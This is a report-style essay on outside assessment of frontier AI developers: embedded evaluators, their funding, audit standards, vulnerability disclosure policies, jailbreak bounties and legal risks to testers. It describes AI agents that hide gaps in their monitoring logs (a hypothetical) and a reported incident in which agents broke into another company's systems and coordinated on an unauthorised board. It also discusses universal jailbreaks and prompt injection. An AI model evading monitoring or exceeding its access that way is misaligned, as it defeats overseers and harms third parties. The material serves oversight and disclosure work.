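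METR had less protection when it reviewed Anthropic's August risk report. The review came out three weeks after the October announcement, but METR notes that Anthropic had the right to redact *any* non-public information from it. METR could disclose that Anthropic had used this right and whether any finding depended heavily on the redacted information.

Anthropic's other outside evaluators have weaker terms. The company is setting up three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions that they can publicly dispute. METR is the only evaluator in the top tier, which also gives access similar to an employee's. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the lowest tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical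 and biological weapons in the August report, and Anthropic will consider giving it more freedom afterwards.

Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. But a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners, whereas Anthropic chose METR and could end the arrangement. Doing so would harm its reputation, since, as Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) notes, it has publicly committed to outside assessment and signed a White House accord in which AI companies promised to work with external auditors or evaluators. METR is also freer to disclose its findings than bank examiners, who normally keep theirs confidential.

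These terms followed hard bargaining. Reuters reported that week that both Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they feared losing trade secrets. But the information a company most wants to protect may also be what an assessor needs to judge a model's risks.

### Four assessors at OpenAI

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised in September 2026 that outside evaluators would get "employee-like access" at his company too. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations, whose tasks are narrower than his promise suggested.

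| Assessor | What it will examine | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, training in which a model learns from rewards | Versions of the model saved during that run, transcripts and monitoring records |
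| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own tests for problems such as deception | Six weeks from early December, with a handful of models and selected tests |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Researchers on site, using Goodfire's own analysis software |

The assessors write their own reports, but OpenAI can ask them to remove confidential information and delay publication. According to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026), the seven principles OpenAI set out for outside assessors in September include time to fix a finding before publication.

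Under its agreement with Apollo, OpenAI may withhold information if sharing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavourable. The same applies to redactions, but OpenAI can remove the evidence behind a conclusion and leave only the conclusion.

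A separate rule covers conversations. Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a team turned off a monitoring system for a week. Apollo can't publish this unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it in some other way. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from rumours but also gives the company a say over some of the most useful evidence an embedded assessor could collect.

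OpenAI also decides whom Apollo may talk to, although Apollo can suggest people. If anyone else approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), she asked readers to imagine being an employee under those conditions. OpenAI replied that embedded assessments have no established standards yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time.

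Transluce doesn't describe its access as employee-like either. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms in unusual detail. OpenAI must approve each team member and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce will study at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish results about such models. It can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions.

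Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted report, so it should see everything Transluce found, even if the public doesn't.

Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI has the final say on much of what the assessors can investigate and gives each of them different terms. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the work but notes that none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. He also quotes three safety researchers, whom OpenAI had recently dismissed, who argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They may have a grievance, but the published terms support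 their main point, because an assessor confined to one training run or a few approved tests is unlikely to find a problem elsewhere.

OpenAI hasn't delivered what Altman promised, as critics say. But the terms are clearly better than the 2025 contracts, under which an assessor might have needed permission even to describe the restrictions it worked under.

### Where the money comes from

An assessor that depends on one developer's money has a reason to keep that developer happy. METR relies mainly on donations. It hasn't accepted funding from AI companies, and it turns down donations from people who work at the leading ones. It does accept large amounts of free model use from the companies it assesses. This makes METR less dependent on them than being paid by them would, but a developer that withdrew the free use would make METR's research more expensive.

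Transluce takes no payment for its OpenAI pilot, although OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides equipment and workspace. Goodfire's independence is harder to judge. Mowshowitz cites a report that OpenAI considered buying the company for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Refusing such an offer is a sign of independence. But the main audience for Goodfire's findings will be OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the project looks much like contract work.

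Anthropic has chosen non-profits and a commercial partner, the consulting firm Accenture. The two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Accenture is too large to depend on Anthropic for its survival, but it also earns money by helping businesses and governments adopt AI, so it would gain little from a finding that discouraged them from doing so. Anthropic acknowledges that nobody has settled how to fund independent evaluation.

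One proposal is to break the financial link between a developer and its assessor. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* argues that donations are too small and unpredictable, and that leading AI companies should pay into a common fund. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that these companies created, would help start it. A pooled fund would make it harder for one company to punish an assessor for a bad report. All the companies might still prefer lenient assessors, so the assessors' independence would depend heavily on who decided how to spend the money.

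### AEF-1 and AVERI's assurance levels

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, can help readers compare assessments carried out on such different terms. The forum is a group of organisations that assess AI, and its standard covers the minimum conditions under which outside evaluators should operate.

Transluce will rely on AEF-1 when it documents the conditions of its OpenAI pilot. It can report that it took no payment but that OpenAI approved its staff. It can list the models and records it saw and the requests that OpenAI refused. It can say that it controlled the text, apart from OpenAI's redactions and the ban on results about internal models. A reader could then see that Transluce wasn't free to report everything it learned. But an assessor could work under good conditions and still run a poor test.

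Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, launched the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026. He and more than 30 other researchers proposed a more ambitious system of audits, in which outsiders would check developers' claims about safety and security and compare their practices with agreed standards. The auditors would see confidential information and have to keep it secure.

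The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, from AAL-1 to AAL-4. At higher levels, the auditor takes less on trust. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes AAL-1 as a time-limited audit that roughly matches current practice, with limited testing and restricted access to models. AAL-4 would be continuous and designed to withstand the company's attempts to deceive the auditor. The proposal calls this level "treaty-grade" because rival countries might one day need to rely on such checks.

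Suppose a developer claims to monitor all its internal AI agents. An auditor at the lowest level might read the company's description of the system and test a sample over a few weeks. An auditor at the highest level would need a way to notice if the company had left some agents off the list or altered the records. Both could honestly report finding no problem, but the second report would be much stronger evidence.

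AVERI doesn't intend to do these audits itself. Brundage told Fortune (*Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*, 2026) that existing accounting and testing firms or new companies could do them. By its launch, AVERI had raised $7.5 million of the $13 million it wanted for 14 staff and two years of work. Its donors include current and former employees of leading AI developers, but no executives. METR's rules would bar METR from taking money from the current employees, so even organisations focused on independence disagree about what it requires.

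Ajeya Cotra, a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, thinks the science can't yet support the audits people are discussing. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026), she argues that companies don't make standard claims about risk that an auditor could confirm or refute. Nobody has a settled method for measuring whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, so an auditor asked to certify that it won't would have to rely on judgement, which readers would have to trust.

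This is a serious problem for audits of how dangerous a model is, but less so for audits of what a company did. An auditor can check whether a developer ran the tests it promised, or monitored the agents it was supposed to, without first resolving the scientific questions about AI risk.

### What a customer can check

ForHumanity, a non-profit that writes criteria for auditing AI, points out in its *Guidance on Supporting AAA System Procurement v1.0* (2026) that most organisations buy AI systems instead of building them. A buyer can't place six people in the vendor's office for four months. Before a hospital lets its staff use the email assistant, it will usually send the vendor a questionnaire, ask for certificates and negotiate a contract.

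The questionnaire might cover where the vendor stores emails, whether anyone trains models on them, how the vendor tests for prompt injection and how quickly it reports a breach. The vendor writes the answers itself, so they are no more independent than its advertising. But they are more specific, and a false answer may give the hospital a legal claim if the contract refers to it.

An outside accounting firm writes a SOC 2 report on a company's controls for security and, if the company chooses, for availability, confidentiality, privacy and the accuracy of its processing. For a Type 1 report, the firm assesses the design of those controls on a particular date. For a Type 2 report, it also tests whether they worked over a period, often six months or a year. The hospital could use a Type 2 report to check whether the vendor promptly removes the accounts of employees who leave.

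The hospital needs to read the scope of a SOC 2 report because it can leave out the controls of a supplier, such as the developer of the assistant's language model. The vendor also chooses and pays the accounting firm and usually shares the report only with people who agree to keep it confidential.

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is an international standard for how an organisation manages AI. To earn a certificate, a company has to show an outside certifier that it has assigned responsibilities, assesses the risks and effects of its AI systems and corrects problems. The certificate shows that the company has a process for dealing with prompt injection and other risks, but not how often an injection succeeds.

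A contractual right to test gives the hospital direct evidence. Its security team could set up an account with invented patient data, send it emails with hidden instructions and see whether the data leaks. Suppose the team makes 300 independent attempts and all of them fail. If an attack had a 1 percent chance of working each time, the chance of this result would be

(1 − 0.01)^300 ≈ 0.05,

so the team can be fairly confident that the success rate for attacks of this kind is below 1 percent. At a success rate of 0.2 percent, however, all 300 attempts would fail about 55 percent of the time. And a real attacker may use an attack that the hospital didn't think of.

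The vendor may also change the model the following week, so ForHumanity wants buyers to keep monitoring AI systems after purchase. The hospital could ask for notice of major changes and the right to repeat its tests. If it finds a flaw, it can refuse to renew the contract, which gives the vendor a strong reason to listen. But a confidentiality clause may stop the hospital from warning the vendor's other customers.

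### A flaw that appears only in internal logs

Suppose a developer uses AI agents to write its own software, and some of the agents learn to interrupt the program that records their actions. They always restore it before anyone looks. The public product works normally, and the only sign is a pattern of short gaps in the company's internal logs.

An uninvited researcher is free to publish this flaw but has no way to find it. The hospital can't find it either, even with a good contract. METR's staff at Anthropic could find it if they looked at the right logs. Anthropic couldn't stop them from reporting that its agents had been evading monitoring, though it might be able to remove technical details. At OpenAI, Apollo could report the same flaw if it had seen it in the logs, but would need OpenAI's confirmation if it knew about it only from an engineer. If the agents ran on an internal-only model,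 Transluce could tell OpenAI and the board's committee but not the public.

If an embedded assessor had a 60 percent chance of finding such a flaw and then a 50 percent chance of being able to tell the public, the developer would hear about 60 percent of these flaws and the public about 30 percent. With only uninvited researchers, both figures would be zero. For a flaw that anyone can see in the public product, uninvited researchers could easily do better, because a large group of them might find it sooner and could publish all the evidence.

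Restrictions on publication still make findings harder to check. If OpenAI removes the log entries and leaves only the conclusion, other researchers can't tell whether the gaps had an innocent cause, such as a server restarting. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry ministry (ISED), recommends as much transparency as possible by default, with enough detail for readers to judge an evaluation's quality and limits. In this case, the assessor could at least publish how many logs it examined, how it chose them and which explanations it ruled out.

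In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board. Hugging Face could investigate the intrusion from its side, but the agents' messages and reasoning were in OpenAI's records. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) studied those records on OpenAI's premises for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. They reported that OpenAI had redacted nothing important to their conclusions apart from the exceptions they noted.

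The three investigators had more trouble with time and scope. They spent only six days on site and, as Greenblatt notes in his summary, concentrated on 7 to 13 July, the period OpenAI had defined as the incident. About 1,200 agents had used the message board that week. The investigators couldn't read all that material themselves, so they gave much of the analysis to other AI agents, whose work Greenblatt said was often incomplete, wrong or overconfident. A few more weeks with the logs would probably have helped them more than limiting OpenAI's right to redact the report.

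## What vendors accept and how they receive reports

Assessors inside a company know whom to tell when they find a flaw, but everyone else depends on the company's public reporting channels and on whether it is willing to accept reports of that kind of flaw. In 2025, more than a third of AI vendors had no such channel, and most of the others didn't mention AI in their reporting rules.

### The policies of 264 vendors

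Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors*, took 264 companies from the product lists of Gartner, a market research firm. They looked for each company's reporting policy on its website, on bug bounty platforms and through search engines. They found policies for 168 companies, some little more than a contact address. The other 96, or 36 percent, had no visible channel for reports. The researchers may have missed a few policies, but someone trying to report a flaw would probably have missed them too.

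About 40 percent of the 264 vendors paid for reports, and 16 percent accepted them without paying. The remaining 8 percent gave an address but had no formal process. Only 48 vendors (18 percent) explicitly mentioned AI flaws or AI products. Companies that supply models did better: 48 percent mentioned AI, and only 8 percent had no channel. Of the companies that sell platforms for data science and machine learning, 68 percent had no channel, although many of their products are harder for attackers to reach than a public chatbot.

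The researchers then counted how often the policies accepted or excluded particular kinds of flaw.

| Kind of flaw | Accepted | Excluded | Share accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 | 100% |
| Model extraction | 9 | 1 | 90% |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 | 86% |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 | 71% |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 | 45% |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 | 27% |
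| Invented facts | 1 | 6 | 14% |

These percentages rest on very few policies. Only 11 mentioned jailbreaks, so if one more of them had accepted jailbreak reports, the share would have risen from 27 to 36 percent. The order of the rows is more informative than the exact figures. Vendors readily accept reports of flaws that expose customers' data or the vendor's intellectual property, but are much less willing to accept complaints about what a model writes.

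Piao and colleagues found that vendors were most likely to accept AI flaws when the policy defined them by the security rule they broke, so how a finder describes a flaw may matter. A finder who reports that a stranger's email can make an assistant leak bank details has a better chance of acceptance than one who describes the same flaw as a way to manipulate the model.

The study sorts vendors into three groups by their attitude to AI flaws:

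- **Proactive (46 vendors).** Nine of these explain in detail which AI flaws they want to hear about. Another 29 add AI products or types of attack to an existing list, and eight send AI reports to a separate address that pays nothing.
- **Silent (115 vendors).** These have a policy that doesn't mention AI. For 49 of them, the platform that hosts the policy has added AI categories to its form. A finder can select "prompt injection" there without knowing whether the vendor will accept it.
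- **Restrictive (103 vendors).** Seven of these refuse AI reports. The other 96 are the vendors with no channel for any kind of flaw.

The label "restrictive" is a little misleading, because nearly all the vendors it covers just haven't set up a reporting channel. Few companies have considered AI reports and rejected them, and one that did, the Brazilian bank Nubank, described the exclusion as temporary.

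Most vendors that pay for AI flaws pay the same for them as for other flaws. Of the 33 bounties with public information about AI rewards, 20 used the same prices for both, nine paid more for AI flaws than for most others of similar severity, and four paid less.

Companies were also slow to update their rules. The earliest mention of AI the researchers found was from December 2018, when Tripadvisor excluded its AI product from its bounty. Academics published the first model extraction attack in 2016, but no vendor explicitly accepted reports of such attacks until Google and Microsoft did in 2023.

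Piao and colleagues also compared the policies with the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies heavily on news reports. It held 1,130 incidents at the end of 2024, about 320 of which involved vendors whose policies mentioned AI. Discrimination and toxic content made up 26 percent of these, failures of a system's safety or abilities 25 percent, and misinformation 15 percent. Model theft and adversarial examples (inputs altered to fool a model) made up less than 10 percent, although Amazon, Meta and Microsoft give them a lot of attention.

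The mismatch doesn't necessarily mean that vendors have the wrong priorities. Journalists are more likely to notice a chatbot that insults people than a stolen model, and a flaw that a vendor fixes in time never becomes an incident to be counted. Still, people who experience the most widely reported kinds of failure will often find that the vendor's policy doesn't cover those failures.

### Where practice differs from policy

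Vendors may do more or less than their policies promise. Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers, didn't mention AI flaws in its policy, but it fixed one that let a prompt injection run an attacker's commands and published an advisory about it. Some vendors whose policies don't mention AI flaws are therefore probably more receptive to reports than they look.

Other vendors accept reports of flaws but say little about them afterwards. The Next Web reported in *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet* that the three companies paid people who found flaws in AI agents but didn't publicise the problems.

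Policy texts also can't show whether vendors respond to reports. Of the vendors that mention AI, 65 percent make some commitment about how they will respond, compared with 31 percent of the others, but Piao and colleagues couldn't check whether vendors keep these commitments. A better test would be to report the same flaw to many vendors and record what they do. Boucher and Anderson did something close to this when they told several companies that a single invisible change to a text could disrupt their language software. According to Piao and colleagues, the two researchers got little response, and most of the model providers didn't fix the flaw at the time.

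### What the largest developers accept now

The rules have changed a good deal since Piao and colleagues finished collecting policies in August 2025, especially at OpenAI and Anthropic.

| Developer | Flaws its main bounties cover | Where a finder can take a jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Security flaws, for up to $100,000 before bonuses; AI safety flaws such as prompt injection, for up to $7,500 | Occasional private bounties, such as one for biology that offered $25,000 |
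| Anthropic | Flaws in its infrastructure and code | A private bounty for biology, for up to $35,000; an unpaid public programme for cyberattacks; an email address for the rest |
| Google | Conventional security flaws and some attacks on models, such as extraction | Feedback forms inside the product |
| Meta | Conventional security flaws, such as access to other people's accounts | No dedicated route |
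| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | Conventional security flaws | An email address |

OpenAI has two public bounties. The older one is for security flaws, and Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) describes how the company raised its rewards in November. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000 before bonuses, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. Punto Informatico's *OpenAI aumenta i premi per la scoperta delle vulnerabilità* explains the highest figure. OpenAI multiplies the reward by 1.30 if the flaw is in a recent feature and by 1.15 if the report is of high quality, and it adds a bonus for finders with the highest loyalty level. The total implies that this last bonus is also 15 percent:

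$100,000 × 1.30 × 1.15 × 1.15 = $171,925.

Clubic's *Jusqu'à 172 000 dollars pour découvrir une faille dans ChatGPT* notes that OpenAI gives a $172,000 reward as an example and hasn't paid it to anyone. Under the old rates, the firm Parameter Labs received $5,000 for reporting a flaw that let people read private chats.

The newer bounty, which OpenAI (2026) opened in March, covers safety problems that may not count as security vulnerabilities. A finder can report text that hijacks another person's AI agent and makes it leak data or do something harmful, but the attack must work at least half the time. The top reward is $7,500, according to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*. OpenAI may move a report between the bounties, so the same leak could earn very different amounts depending on which team takes it.

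The 50 percent rule keeps OpenAI's staff from spending time on results they can't reproduce, but the threshold is high for this kind of attack. A malicious email that hijacks an assistant one time in ten would not qualify, even though an attacker could send it to many people. Requiring a stable success rate, even a low one, would let in reports of such attacks and still exclude one-off results.

Neither of OpenAI's public bounties covers jailbreaks, but the company sometimes runs private bounties for particular dangers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that got the model to answer all five questions on biological safety. Entrants had to pass vetting and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The bounty covered the model only in the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding product. Applications closed on 22 June, two months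 after they opened.

Anthropic also excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and invented facts from its public bounty, but asks people to report them by email. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that reveals detailed and dangerous information about biology. Unlike OpenAI's, this bounty is open all year to accepted participants, and Anthropic gives them free access to a version of its latest model for testing. They too must sign a non-disclosure agreement.

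Anthropic has a more open arrangement for jailbreaks that get its Fable 5 model to help with cyberattacks. It invites security researchers to submit them. It doesn't pay for submissions, but anyone can make one without signing a non-disclosure agreement. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) attributes the difference to outside pressure. The US government had reportedly suspended access to Fable 5 within days of its launch because of what it could do in cyberattacks, which gave Anthropic a strong reason to show that it could handle such reports.

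In August 2025, Microsoft was among the vendors that gave finders the most guidance. It had a separate severity table for AI flaws and had changed its AI rules more often than any other company Piao and colleagues studied, mostly to adjust how it set rewards.

Finders can sometimes get paid by a third party instead of the vendor. 0DIN, a bounty program that Mozilla runs, buys reports of flaws in other companies' AI applications, including Microsoft's Copilot and OpenAI's Atlas browser. It offers $5,000 to $15,000 for a flaw that lets an attacker run commands through the application. But like vendors, it excludes some flaws, listing prompt injection as "N/A" for Google's Gemini in Workspace.

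### Why vendors exclude jailbreaks

Piao and colleagues recorded the reasons vendors gave for excluding AI flaws of any kind. The most common were that the flaw had no demonstrable impact (eight cases) or was expected behaviour (seven), followed by poor reproducibility (five), low risk (four) and no possible patch (two). Three of these arguments come up repeatedly with jailbreaks.

Google argued that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session. This is a fair reason to ignore a chatbot that swears after an hour of persuasion. Piao and colleagues compare this to a spell-checker correcting an abusive letter, which nobody reports as a bug. The comparison fails when a jailbroken model teaches its user something dangerous, which a spell-checker doesn't do. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak AI models for help with weapons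 and attacks.

Vendors also argue that jailbreaks have no single fix. OpenAI's security bounty treated model problems as unsuitable because they could not be fixed individually and directly. Google has said such problems require "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, because some methods let a developer block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Anthropic's experience supports their view. In a week-long public challenge, 339 people tried to get past its new classifiers, and four teams won a total of $55,000. HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, a marketing summary, credits the teams' jailbreaks with helping Anthropic strengthen the classifiers.

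A vendor only has to decide whether a particular jailbreak report would help it improve its defences. A report can do that even though Google is probably right that nobody can prevent every jailbreak.

Poor reproducibility is a stronger objection to accepting jailbreak reports, and Meta excluded problems that it couldn't reproduce consistently. But a vendor can accept jailbreaks on the condition that they are reproducible, as OpenAI does with prompt injections. The objection also hardly applies to universal jailbreaks, since a technique that works only occasionally isn't universal.

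All three arguments are reasonable for narrow jailbreaks that produce rude or easily found material, but weak for universal jailbreaks that give detailed help with weapons. OpenAI and Anthropic already pay for some of these universal jailbreaks. Both bounties are limited to biology, so a jailbreak tested only on chemical weapons wouldn't qualify for either.

### Reports that got no answer

In October 2025 Barton-Cooper found a universal jailbreak for a model from xAI, now SpaceXAI. The company excluded problems with models from its bounty and told finders to email a safety address. He did so and included screenshots of several very harmful answers, including one with step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply.

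He and Gleave also tried Google's in-product forms. A user can give an answer a thumbs-down and label it "Offensive/Unsafe", but gets no acknowledgement and can't follow what happens next. Another form lets a user explain why an answer is illegal in their country, but warns that Google may take no action. Both forms are for complaints about individual answers and have no place to describe a method that produces thousands of them, which is what Google's engineers would need to know.

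Knowing people at the company helps a finder get a report noticed. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for many of the leading developers before release. He reports that they listen to his organisation but dispute how serious its findings are, decide for themselves when to update their safeguards and don't guarantee to act. He and Barton-Cooper have had to contact individual employees to get attention for some findings, and most finders don't know any employees to contact.

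Both writers look for jailbreaks themselves and would benefit from better treatment, and one unanswered email isn't enough to judge how a company handles other reports. A more recent complaint is about Anthropic, whose written rules are among the most welcoming. iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026), an article on a Greek technology site, relays a researcher's claims that the company doesn't answer emails about its mistakes and that a jailbreak still works. In July, the researcher and people from CERT had described several ways past Claude's safeguards. This is one person's account, but it concerns the kind of report that Anthropic asks people to email.

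Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits, which can discourage companies from recording flaws, also discourages them from replying to reports. They have no direct evidence for this. Ignoring reports would also be a poor way to avoid liability, because the finder keeps a copy of the email, which may become evidence that the company was warned and did nothing. It is at least as likely that companies have too few people answering the reports.

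They want every developer to have a channel for reporting jailbreaks that is open all year and covers many kinds of harm. Running one could be expensive, since someone has to read the reports.

### The British proposal for safeguard bypasses

*From bugs to bypasses*, a joint post by Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) and AI Security Institute (AISI), considers how developers could adapt ordinary vulnerability disclosure to jailbreaks, which it calls "safeguard bypasses". Professional Security reports that the post discusses two kinds of programme, a Safeguard Bypass Disclosure Programme and a Safeguard Bypass Bounty Programme, and bases its advice partly on AISI's experience of judging a public contest to attack AI agents.

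They broadly welcomed the first bypass bounties from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Supports Public Disclosure for AI Safeguard Bypass Threats*. They expect such programmes to help keep safeguards effective after release and to encourage finders to report responsibly. But they set several conditions:

- The developer should already have good basic security practices, or it may not handle the reports properly.
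- It should review its own safeguards and deal with the weaknesses it finds before inviting outsiders.
- It should define the scope clearly, so that participants know what counts as success.
- It should make reports easy to track and reproduce, for example by giving each one a unique number and letting finders copy and share a conversation.

A developer that doesn't review its own product before inviting outside reports will pay outsiders to find flaws it could have found itself, and its staff will spend their time on duplicates. Anthropic's and OpenAI's biology bounties define their scope clearly by giving participants a fixed set of questions to test. Reports made through Google's thumbs-down button are hard for the finder to track because the finder gets no reference number or contact.

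However, the more precisely a developer defines success, the greater the number of dangerous findings that fall outside the scope. A developer could reduce this problem by running a broad, unpaid channel alongside a narrow bounty, as Anthropic does, provided that someone answers the reports sent to the broad channel.

The NCSC and AISI left open what incentives participants need, how public the programmes should be, and how to judge the severity of a bypass when nobody knows where the model will be used. They also warned that a programme doesn't by itself make a model safer, and that sorting and managing the reports could take a lot of work.

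### When AI writes the reports

That work has grown because AI can now produce a convincing report in seconds. According to Clubic, AI tools generated many of the worthless reports that led curl to close its bug bounty.

AI also finds many real flaws. Project Glasswing gave access to Anthropic's Mythos models to organisations that secure critical software. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that the project's partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026. That is nearly twice as many as the records added to the CVE catalogue between January and mid-September. Many vendors would still receive more reports than they could handle even if all the false ones disappeared.

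Suppose a vendor receives 100 reports a week, five of them genuine, and its team can check 40. The backlog grows by 60 a week, so after four weeks 240 reports are waiting, and a new one will take six weeks to reach the front. Someone who has reported a genuine flaw can't tell whether the report is still in the queue or has been ignored.

Jailbreaks could greatly increase the number of reports a vendor receives. Gray Swan's public contest in November alone produced about 160,000 successful messages, and no team could read that many as separate reports. Anthropic's challenge produced more than 300,000 chat interactions but only four winning teams, because most of the prizes required a technique that worked on all or nearly all of a fixed set of questions. Vendors therefore have a good reason not to accept every successful prompt, but they can still accept universal jailbreaks if finders must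 pass a demanding test before submitting.

Vendors have tried several other remedies. Curl stopped paying for reports, which removes the financial reason to send nonsense but also the reward for careful work. Anthropic (2026), in the disclosure policy it replaced in May, required a working demonstration and reserved the right to close theoretical reports written by AI. The demonstration requirement is hard to meet for someone who has seen an agent do something dangerous only once.

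OpenAI instead rewards good reports, paying 15 percent more for a reliable demonstration and a loyalty bonus to finders with a good record. It doesn't describe the new payments as a response to AI-written reports, and larger prizes may attract more such reports. The loyalty bonus doesn't reward newcomers, who may notice flaws that regulars have missed.

Some vendors accept reports only from finders they have vetted. Piao and colleagues found ten companies with private bounties whose scope outsiders couldn't see. Vetting greatly reduces the number of reports, but it leaves everyone else with no way to report flaws to the vendor. Limiting how many reports each person may have open would exclude fewer people, though it would delay the most productive finders along with the careless ones. Two of the vendors in the study gave finders rules on the use of AI, such as requiring them to disclose when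 it had helped write a report. Disclosure takes an honest finder almost no effort, but the requirement is easy to evade.

Vendors can also use AI to check the reports. OpenAI's engineers already use its models to find and reproduce vulnerabilities and to test fixes, in a project called Defense Factory. A model that can reproduce bugs could clear much of a backlog before a person reads the reports. But a dishonest finder could use prompt injection to make a worthless report look valid, much as attackers have tried to do with AI tools that check code.

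## Legal protection for finders and legal duties of developers

Finding a flaw in an AI product often means breaking the vendor's terms of service. Even a vendor that invites flaw reports may then close the finder's account or threaten to sue. If the flaw involves some kinds of material, finding it may also be a crime.

### What a good-faith tester risks

A researcher who wants to know how readily a chatbot will help with fraud has to ask it for fraudulent emails, perhaps hundreds of times. The terms of service forbid such requests, and the researcher's account looks like a fraudster's to the company.

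In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, their 2024 proposal for protecting testers, Longpre and colleagues report that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts used for public-interest research. They withhold most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity. They describe only the case of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author who investigated how Midjourney's image generator copied existing works. Midjourney repeatedly suspended him without warning or refund. A researcher who loses an account may also have to stop unrelated work that depends on it.

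Companies can also sue, and prosecutors can bring charges, under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a 1986 US law against accessing a computer without authorisation or beyond what one's authorisation allows. Its wording fits stealing a password better than logging in normally and typing a jailbreak. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court ruled that a police officer who misused a database he was entitled to search hadn't exceeded his authorised access. This helps testers with valid accounts. But the Court didn't decide whether a contract, such as terms of service, can limit what a user is authorised to access, so a company could still argue that its terms do.

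The US Department of Justice announced in 2022 that prosecutors shouldn't charge people for good-faith security research. The policy doesn't stop companies from suing. Ilona Cohen, HackerOne's chief legal and policy officer, points out in CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* that it may not cover all AI research either. For example, it may not protect someone who tests a hiring model for bias, because they aren't looking for a security flaw.

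Finders may also face claims under Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids circumventing technical measures that control access to copyrighted works, such as the encryption on a DVD. Since software is also subject to copyright, a company might argue that its safeguards are such a measure and that a jailbreak circumvents them.

OpenAI has accused an outsider of hacking at least once. When the New York Times sued it for copyright infringement, OpenAI asked the court to dismiss claims on the grounds that the newspaper had "hacked" ChatGPT to build its case. Longpre and colleagues cite this as a sign that the legal risk is real. But the newspaper was already OpenAI's opponent in court, so the episode is weak evidence of how the company would treat a researcher who reported a flaw.

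Criminal law is harder to deal with, because a company that promises not to sue can't guarantee that nobody will prosecute. Some countries make it a crime to create or possess certain material, such as sexual images of children, whatever the reason. A researcher who checks whether an image generator will produce them could break the law if it does, and anyone who collects flaw reports could receive such an image as evidence. Longpre and colleagues want governments to issue clear guidelines for this kind of testing and, where appropriate, to protect it by statute.

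### Two promises for companies to make

Longpre and colleagues propose two voluntary promises for AI companies to make to people who test in good faith, one of which is a legal safe harbor. The company would treat the research as authorised under the CFAA, make no claims under the DMCA, and waive any terms of service that forbid the research. If someone else sued the researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

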